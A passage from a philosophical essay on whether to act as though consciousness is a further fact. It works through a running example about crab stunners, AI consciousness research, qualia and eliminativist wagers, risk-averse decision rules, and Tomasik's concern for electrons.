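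This method improves on asking people what they care about now, because it allows for their current answers to be mistaken. If Owen says he doesn't care about crabs, he may be wrongly predicting what he would say after studying them for a year. But nobody can fully check such a prediction, and Muehlhauser doesn't expect everyone's values to converge.

In one example from his own life, he hurt his ankle while playing a sport but was concentrating so hard that he didn't notice for about five seconds. He suspects a video would show him favouring it during that time. He cares about the pain that followed but doesn't think he cares about those five seconds. If a fish's response to injury is always like that, he isn't sure he cares about it either.

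The example is relevant to the crab because guarding an injured limb is one of the 17 criteria, and Muehlhauser apparently did something similar before he felt anything. Without using the banned words, Nadia can say that for five seconds, signals from his ankle changed how he ran but didn't reach his attention or speech. She can then ask the factual question of whether a crab's signals get any further than that, and the moral question of whether they matter if they don't. The hermit crab's choice of shell suggests that its signals affect more than how it walks.

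Muehlhauser and Tomasik may disagree about the moral question. Tomasik argues on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk that a brain's judgment that an experience is conscious adds only a little reflection to already complex processing. If there are no qualia, he finds it less plausible that only the experiences people notice have moral weight. So he could care a little about Muehlhauser's five seconds. They could agree on everything that happened in the ankle and the brain and still give those seconds different moral weight.

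Muehlhauser also tests his intuitions on computer programs, because code is more precise than words like "goal" and "experience". He starts with the hero of a simple puzzle game and imagines adding features one at a time. The hero becomes able to plan its route. It gets nociceptors in its outer layer of pixels, and in later versions these send signals to a "brain" in its head, which moves it away from whatever touched it. A health score falls with each injury. Muehlhauser does not think the hero matters morally at any of the steps he describes.

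Yet the game's hero has nociceptors, a pathway to a brain, central processing and movement away from harm. If a few pages of code can meet these four criteria on Sneddon's list, the criteria are worded too loosely to help Nadia much. She should ask what a crab's brain does with a signal, in enough detail that a programmer could distinguish it from what the game does. Muehlhauser says he would start to worry about a program if it became too complicated for him to follow, or if its workings seemed to capture the details of his own experience.

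Muehlhauser's report did affect a decision, even though he never found out whether fish are conscious. He had hoped to find a good reason to draw a line among animals with nervous systems, for example between those with a cortex and those without, but he found none. He therefore saw little justification for treating chickens as much more likely to be conscious than fish. People kill far more fish than chickens, and some ways to help fish looked cheap, so Open Philanthropy began to look into grants for fish welfare. His search for a line was useful here, though he called his own probabilities "made-up" and wasn't sure they were much use for decisions.

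### Research on AI systems

Researchers who study AI systems also have to choose between trying to find out whether a system is conscious and asking a different question. *AI and Consciousness* (Comșa, 2026) describes two ways of trying to find out. Researchers can check whether an AI system has features that scientific theories link to consciousness in humans, such as a global workspace, or they can combine the evidence across many theories into an overall probability. Comșa, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks both methods are legitimate within their assumptions. But a system can count as conscious on one theory and unconscious on another, and Comșa doubts that either method can settle whether AI systems can have experiences at all.

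Much of this work would be useful even if there were no such fact. If researchers find a global workspace in a language model, a realist can treat it as evidence of experience and an eliminativist can treat it as part of a description of the model, as they do with the crab's abilities. The eliminativist would object only to the final step of using a test to certify that the system is "really" conscious or a meter to measure how much it is suffering.

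The difference is clearest in how researchers treat a model's own statements. Developers train models on human writing and often train them further in how to talk about themselves, so Comșa thinks that neither a yes nor a no from a model is good evidence about whether it is conscious. But someone who doesn't assume there is a fact to discover can still study these statements to help explain why any system comes to believe it has qualia. Ideally, researchers would remove all talk of experience, and everything closely related to it, from a model's training text. If the model still came up with the hard problem of consciousness, that would suggest that the puzzle arises from something general about how minds represent themselves, not just from a quirk of human brains. The experiment would be extremely difficult, and it could show only whether the model's talk about experience had been a good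 reason for treating it in some way, not how a company should treat it.

Comșa wants more research on why people see AI systems as conscious and what happens when they do. In one survey Comșa cites, about 20% of American adults thought that sentient AI already existed. People who see a mind in a chatbot may have longer and more meaningful conversations with it, but they may also be easier to manipulate. A company that learned which features of a chatbot make people see a mind in it could change those features. Someone who thinks no machine could ever feel anything has as much reason to want this research as someone who thinks machines already do.

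Some reasons to protect an AI system don't depend on its feelings either. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of families who regard an AI as an ancestor and a link to their past. They may feel obliged to save it from deletion because of its place in the family, whether or not they think it can feel pain. A court could consider the family's loss without having to determine what the AI feels.

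The proposal in *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (McClelland, 2026) comes close to passing the test. McClelland thinks people can't find out whether an AI is conscious, but may be able to find out whether it has valenced states, which are states that would feel good or bad if they were conscious. He compares this to asking whether sharks experience colour. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so people can conclude that sharks don't experience colour without settling whether they experience anything. Similarly, an AI without valenced states can't suffer, whether or not it is conscious.

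McClelland cites experiments in which researchers let language models leave conversations and recorded which ones they left. These experiments resemble those with hermit crabs and shells, but a model's behaviour is harder to interpret than a crab's because the model may have learned from human writing how someone who disliked a conversation would behave.

McClelland's question still contains the word "conscious", so strictly it fails the second condition. The shark example avoids this problem because people can describe colour discrimination in terms of cells and light. To do the same for valence, McClelland would need to say what makes a state good or bad for a system without mentioning how it would feel. One could try defining a bad state as one that the system works to end, but then a thermostat might have bad states.

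His proposal also works better for excluding systems from moral concern than for including them. If an AI has valenced states, people still can't tell whether protecting it would help anyone until they know whether it is conscious. McClelland recommends avoiding the problem by not building such systems, though he accepts that this could mean giving up some benefits of advanced AI. Nadia can't avoid it that way because the crabs already exist.

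*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) argues that people need to refine the question about AI in light of their theoretical commitments, and ask whether an AI system could have rich and varied experiences rather than any experience at all. This helps panpsychists in particular. If everything has some experience, then asking whether a system has any gets the same answer for a chatbot, a crab and a saucepan, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. The refined question could affect a decision, but nobody can ask it without using "experience" or a synonym, so it still fails the second condition.

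### The question the test leaves out

A realist will think the test is badly flawed. Nadia wanted to know whether crabs suffer when cooks boil them alive. Under the test, she can ask about shells, nerve signals, English usage and her own values, but not whether crabs suffer. If it is a fact that the crab hurts, nothing else she could learn would matter more to her decision. The realist will say her question fails the test only because English has no other way to put it.

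An eliminativist can ask, as Carnap did, what evidence both sides would accept as relevant. The realist can reply that some questions have answers even though nobody has any evidence about them, and that what a crab can feel isn't limited by what people can say or find out.

The realist could also propose an exception to the second condition for concepts that nobody can put in other words. But people who believed in *élan vital* could have asked for the same exception, and then biologists who knew everything a virus does would still have to take seriously the question of whether it is *really* alive. So the realist has to explain why consciousness deserves the exception. The obvious explanation is that Ruth has been burned and knows that it hurt, while nobody was ever acquainted with *élan vital* in that way. An eliminativist will say that Ruth is wrong about what she knows, which returns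 both sides to the dispute the test was supposed to help Nadia avoid.

Nadia can still thoroughly describe to the restaurant chain how crabs behave when cooks boil them and what happens in their nerves. If the owner then asks whether boiling hurts the crabs, a realist will think he has asked the right question.

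## Acting while unsure whether consciousness is a further fact

Nadia may never find out whether the realist or the eliminativist is right, but the restaurant chain still has to decide about the stunners. Tomasik is uncertain too. He thinks eliminativism is most likely right, but many smart people disagree with him. On Reducing Suffering, he asks whether people can choose how to act by comparing what would be at stake on each view, without first working out which is true. He considers two wagers, which support opposite conclusions.

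### The qualia wager

Suppose Nadia believes that only qualia matter. Stunning would spare the crabs pain worth 100 and impose a burden of 60 on people through higher prices and extra work. For simplicity, suppose that crabs have qualia if anyone does.

| | Qualia exist | Qualia don't exist |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the stunners | 100 − 60 = 40 | 0 |
| Don't buy them | 0 | 0 |

On Nadia's view, if there are no qualia, neither what happens to the crabs in the pot nor the higher price customers pay matters. The right-hand column therefore can't affect her choice, and she should act as if qualia exist, even if she thinks there is only one chance in a thousand that they do.

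The zeros depend on the assumption that Nadia can't affect any world where qualia exist. But Tomasik thinks the wager could work without it. If every possible world is real, a zombie Nadia has a conscious twin in a physically identical world, and the twin makes the same choices. The zombie should then choose what is best for the twin, which again means acting as if qualia exist.

Tomasik still finds the wager "fishy". Someone who cared only about God's commands could use the same argument to conclude that she should act as if God exists, since otherwise nothing matters. But if she learned that there was no God, she could still love her neighbour as Jesus taught. People have revised their basic picture of the world many times, and Tomasik expects them to do it again, so he thinks values that depend on one such picture will probably turn out to be about things that don't exist. If everyone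 turned out to be a zombie, life would still seem important to him, and he would suspect that people had been wrong to value only qualia.

Tomasik has also argued against a similar wager about moral facts. *Why the Modesty Argument for Moral Realism Fails* compares it to praying to an "Omnibenevolent Square Circle" because the prayer would do enormous good if such a thing existed. An eliminativist who thinks the idea of qualia is equally confused could assign zero probability to their existence, but that requires a degree of confidence about consciousness that Tomasik doesn't claim to have.

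The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tests the wager about moral facts with a bet. An angel offers you $100 if there are moral facts over and above the natural world. If there aren't, she will burn you, your family and a hundred children alive. Someone who thinks nothing matters without such facts should accept, even if they think the facts are very unlikely to exist, but Carlsmith thinks the deal is terrible.

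The bet works just as well against the qualia wager. Suppose Nadia thinks there is a 1% chance that qualia exist, and Martha will pay her if they do and burn everyone if they don't. On average Nadia gains a dollar. But suppose she also thinks there is a 1% chance that people would matter even without qualia. The chance that Martha burns people who matter is then 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1%. Since there are more than a hundred people, taking the bet would on average burn at least one person who matters in exchange for a dollar. So Nadia can rely on the zeros in the table only if she is almost completely sure of them.

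Even then she might refuse, simply because she doesn't want the children to burn. Carlsmith illustrates this with three tribes who protect the temples of a god called Galumph. One tribe has stopped believing in Galumph but still loves its temples. A sorcerer offers to add a few bricks to the other tribes' temples and burn all thousand temples of the unbelievers. If the tribes count only what protects Galumph, they will accept, because the unbelievers have no Galumph to lose. Nadia's table similarly leaves out what people would still care about in a world without qualia.

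### The eliminativist wager

The other wager starts from the thought that we would care about ourselves and others whether or not qualia exist. So perhaps we cared about something other than qualia all along. If Nadia cares about what happens in the crabs' nerves and how it drives them to escape, the numbers in her table are the same whether or not qualia exist.

| | Qualia exist | Qualia don't exist |
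|---|---|---|
| Buy the stunners | 40 | 40 |
| Don't buy them | 0 | 0 |

She can then act as if qualia don't exist, because their existence would make no difference to what she should do.

In support of this, Tomasik considers a form of dualism in which brains carry out all the processing and a further law adds a "consciousness gloss" to some of it. He asks why the gloss should matter more than the processes underneath it. A realist can reply, as with the silly putty, that the gloss makes a burn hurt.

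Tomasik calls the wager only suggestive, because what people care about can depend on how things turn out. If he became certain that people stopped existing whenever they left his field of vision, he might stop caring about them while they were gone, but that is no reason to ignore them now. Similarly, someone can consistently care only about qualia if there are any, and care about zombies if there aren't. He admits he feels strongly that only qualia matter. The wager inclines him to care somewhat about zombies even if qualia exist, but it doesn't fully convince him.

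Nadia buys the stunners in both tables, so the crab example doesn't show how the choice of wager matters. Suppose the chain also has a kitchen robot that responds to damage just as a crab does, and Nadia accepts Pearce's view that digital computers have no experiences. She can ignore the robot under the qualia wager, but it counts as much as a crab under the eliminativist wager. She needs to know whether qualia exist only if she has the fallback values that Tomasik describes, because then she should ignore the robot if qualia exist and protect it if they don't.

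Tomasik also considers two opposing arguments about how much people can know. If the feeling of an explanatory gap is a mistake, people may be making other large mistakes, and their efforts to do good may achieve nothing. That seems a reason to bet that the gap is real. But if it is real, science faces a great mystery and nobody can ever be certain which creatures are conscious, which seems a reason to bet that it isn't. Both arguments are weak, and Nadia's choice about the stunners hardly depends on how good people are at metaphysics.

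### Probabilities and degrees of care

A realist might say insects have a small probability of being conscious, while an eliminativist would say we should care about insects a little. Tomasik writes *p*(*e*) for the realist's probability that a being *e* is conscious and *d*(*e*) for the eliminativist's degree of care for it. He doesn't expect the two numbers always to match, since an eliminativist might care about a feature that a realist thinks is irrelevant to consciousness. But he thinks they are usually close enough to support the same broad conclusions, and that his recommendations might not change much if he became a realist.

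Suppose someone can help 1,000 animals, and helping one is worth 1 unit of value if that animal counts fully. The realist thinks there is a 10% chance that all of them are conscious and a 90% chance that none is. The eliminativist knows all about their nervous systems and has settled on a weight of 0.1 for each. Both calculate an expected benefit of 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 units. Both therefore help if it means giving up 80 units of value, and neither helps if it means giving up 150.

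They part if someone offers to tell them, before they choose, whether the animals are conscious. When helping costs 150, the realist would otherwise do nothing. After a yes, which has a 10% chance, the realist would help and gain 1,000 − 150 = 850. The answer is therefore worth

0.1 × (1,000 − 150) = 85

to the realist, in the sense of the value of information. It is worth nothing to the eliminativist, who has no fact left to learn and whose weights won't change.

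The answer can be valuable to the realist even when both would help. If helping costs 80, a no would save the realist 80, so the answer is worth 0.9 × 80 = 72. If helping costs more than 1,000, the answer is worth nothing to the realist either, because even a yes wouldn't justify the expense.

A perfect answer would be worth 85 units to the realist, but nobody can provide one. Suppose a study has a 20% chance of raising the probability that the animals are conscious to 40%, and otherwise lowers it to 2.5%. After the encouraging result, helping would bring an expected gain of 400 − 150 = 250, so the study is worth 0.2 × 250 = 50. A study that could raise the probability only to 14% would be worth nothing, because the expected benefit of helping would still be less than 150. If Block is right that we can't describe what good evidence about a creature like Commander Data would be, the realist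 may be unable to find any useful study.

An eliminativist who knew less about the animals' nerves would also have something to learn, and eliminativists can be unsure of their values too. Muehlhauser, an illusionist, gave the Gazami crab a 7% probability of being conscious, in a sense he had loosely defined with human examples, and a 20% probability of having a kind of consciousness he would care about. The second number was higher because he suspected his concern would turn out to extend slightly beyond that definition. His moral judgments are forecasts he could improve, so he has reason to fund research and take time to think.

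### Risk

So far the realist has chosen by expected value, but many people would pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reserves the word "precautionary" for such choices. Paying 10 to avoid a 1% chance of losing 500 is precautionary in this sense, because the expected loss is only 5.

Clatterbuck's *Prioritizing animals of uncertain sentience* models this attitude with a formula from the philosopher Lara Buchak. The formula starts with the worst possible result and adds the improvement a better result would bring, multiplied by the square of that result's probability. Squaring makes the probability smaller, so the better result counts for less.

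In the example, suppose the 1,000 animals are in pain worth −1 each if they are conscious, and helping would end it. If the realist does nothing, the worst result is −1,000, with a 90% chance of avoiding it. The formula gives

−1,000 + 0.9² × 1,000 = −190

Helping means a loss of 150 whatever the truth is, so this realist helps. The eliminativist doesn't help, because not helping means a certain loss of 100 and helping means a certain loss of 150.

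Clatterbuck also describes a different fear, of spending money and achieving nothing. Suppose helping costs 80. The worst that can happen is that the animals feel nothing and the realist has wasted the 80. There is a 10% chance of doing 1,000 better than that, so the formula now gives

−80 + 0.1² × 1,000 = −70

This realist does nothing, although the average gain from helping is 20. The eliminativist is certain of that gain, and helps.

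| | Help at a cost of 80? | Help at a cost of 150? |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminativist with settled weights | Yes | No |
| Realist who goes by averages | Yes | No |
| Realist who fears the worst result | Yes | Yes |
| Realist who fears achieving nothing | No | No |

The fear of achieving nothing can reverse a much larger choice. In Clatterbuck's example, a donor can help either 100 million shrimp, which have a 10% chance of being sentient, or 1,000 people. The shrimp project does two and a half times as much good on average, but when the 10% chance is squared to account for this fear, the project for people comes out four times better.

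A realist with this fear might also spread the money over several kinds of animal. With five species at 10% each, the chance that at least one is conscious is about 41%, if the chances are independent. They may not be, since insects might all have inherited consciousness from a common ancestor or all lack it. An eliminativist with settled weights has no such reason to spread the money.

The fear of achieving nothing may not be reasonable. Greaves and colleagues, whom Clatterbuck cites, object that someone with this fear cares about being the cause of good things as well as about how the world goes. Clatterbuck answers that it might be good in itself for more possible futures to be better than they would have been otherwise.

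### Suffering in electrons

Small weights and small probabilities can lead to alarming results when there are enough candidates. There are about 10^19 insects. If each counts for a millionth of a person, together they count for 10^13 people, over a thousand times the human population. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong disagree about how to respond to such results. One is tempted to accept that humanity doesn't deserve its usual priority, while the other would rather change the principles that imply it.

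Tomasik goes much further in *Is There Suffering in Fundamental Physics*. An electron receives a signal that another electron is near and moves away, which he sees as an extremely crude version of noticing and avoiding something harmful. He feels very slight sympathy for it. But as his table-maximiser example showed, there are so many electrons that together they could outweigh everyone alive, even if each had only a tiny weight.

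He limits how much weight he gives to electrons. He suggests giving about 10% of his resources to obvious suffering such as that of higher animals, 25% to insects and similar creatures, 40% to digital minds in the far future, and 25% to the most speculative possibilities, including physics. On the website Reducing Suffering, he says he is comfortable limiting his concern for particles because he thinks their qualia aren't "real". If he thought electrons might really suffer, he would feel more pressure to multiply the numbers and accept the result. Even then, he might give them much less weight because their experiences could be very unlike any he knows.

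A realist would find such a limit harder to justify. If there is a fact about whether electrons suffer, spending only a quarter of the budget on them doesn't make their suffering less likely. An eliminativist who dislikes the result of the multiplication can lower the weights, since they only express what the eliminativist cares about. But an eliminativist who gives every electron a fixed weight and adds them up will have the same problem as the realist.

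The realist's problem would disappear if people discovered what consciousness is and became nearly certain that atoms don't have it. This solution isn't available to an eliminativist like Tomasik, whose tiny concern for atoms would remain until he changed his mind about what matters. But if qualia aren't physical, people may never discover which things have them, and the realist's small probability that atoms are conscious could last as long as Tomasik's concern.

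In *Two Envelopes Problem for Brain Size and Moral Uncertainty*, Tomasik rejects the argument that physics deserves attention because so much would be at stake if it mattered. He points out that someone could equally well start from the electrons and say that people might matter vastly more than physics does, in which case more would be at stake in helping people.

### Comparing values across the two views

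The same essay uses a simpler case to show what has gone wrong. You can spare either one person or two elephants some pain. You think there is a 50% chance that an elephant counts as much as a person, and a 50% chance that it counts a quarter as much because its brain is smaller. (Tomasik knows that his figure for elephant brains is out of date.)

If you set the person's value at 1, the two elephants together are worth either 2 or 0.5. The average is 1.25, so you should help the elephants. But if you keep the same opinions and instead set the value of the two elephants at 1, the person is worth either 0.5 or 2. The average is again 1.25, so you should help the person.

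Tomasik thinks this problem can be solved when we are unsure only about facts. If you value only the firing of certain neurons, and you know how much of it occurs in people but are unsure how much occurs in elephants, you can measure both in firings and average over the possible amounts for elephants. When we are unsure what to value, he thinks there is no correct unit. *The Moral Two Envelopes Problem and the Moral Weights* defends a project that estimates how much different animals' welfare counts. It accepts that some ways of averaging are wrong but denies that the project uses them.

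The problem returns if Nadia gives realism and eliminativism a 50% chance each. Suppose that as a realist she thinks there is a 10% chance that a crab's pain counts as much as a person's, and as an eliminativist she gives it a weight of 0.3. If a person's pain matters equally on both views, the crab's pain counts for 0.2 of the person's on average. But she might think that pain matters ten times as much if it is really felt. The person's pain is then worth 10 on realism and 1 on eliminativism, while the crab's has an expected worth of 1 on realism and 0.3 on eliminativism. Averaged over both views, the crab's pain counts for about 0.12 of the person's. If she thinks pain doesn't matter at all unless it is really felt, as the qualia wager assumes, the crab's pain counts for 0.1 of the person's, the same as if she were certain of realism.

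She could decide a human burn matters the same amount whichever view is true. This has some appeal, because people know and care about their own burns before they have any theory of what a burn is. Tomasik says he mostly cares about whatever he is referring to when he talks about his conscious experiences, which he expects to be physical. But a realist who thinks burns are bad only because of a felt hurt beyond the physical won't agree that they would be just as bad without it.

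Tomasik prefers to imagine a parliament in his head. If he is torn between giving a chicken two-thirds of a person's moral weight and giving it a tenth, he lets a faction for each view bargain over how to spend his resources instead of averaging the two. Nadia could let her realist faction fund research on crabs and her eliminativist faction protect the kitchen robot, without deciding how much a burn matters on one view compared with the other. If both factions would buy the stunners, they don't need to bargain over that purchase.
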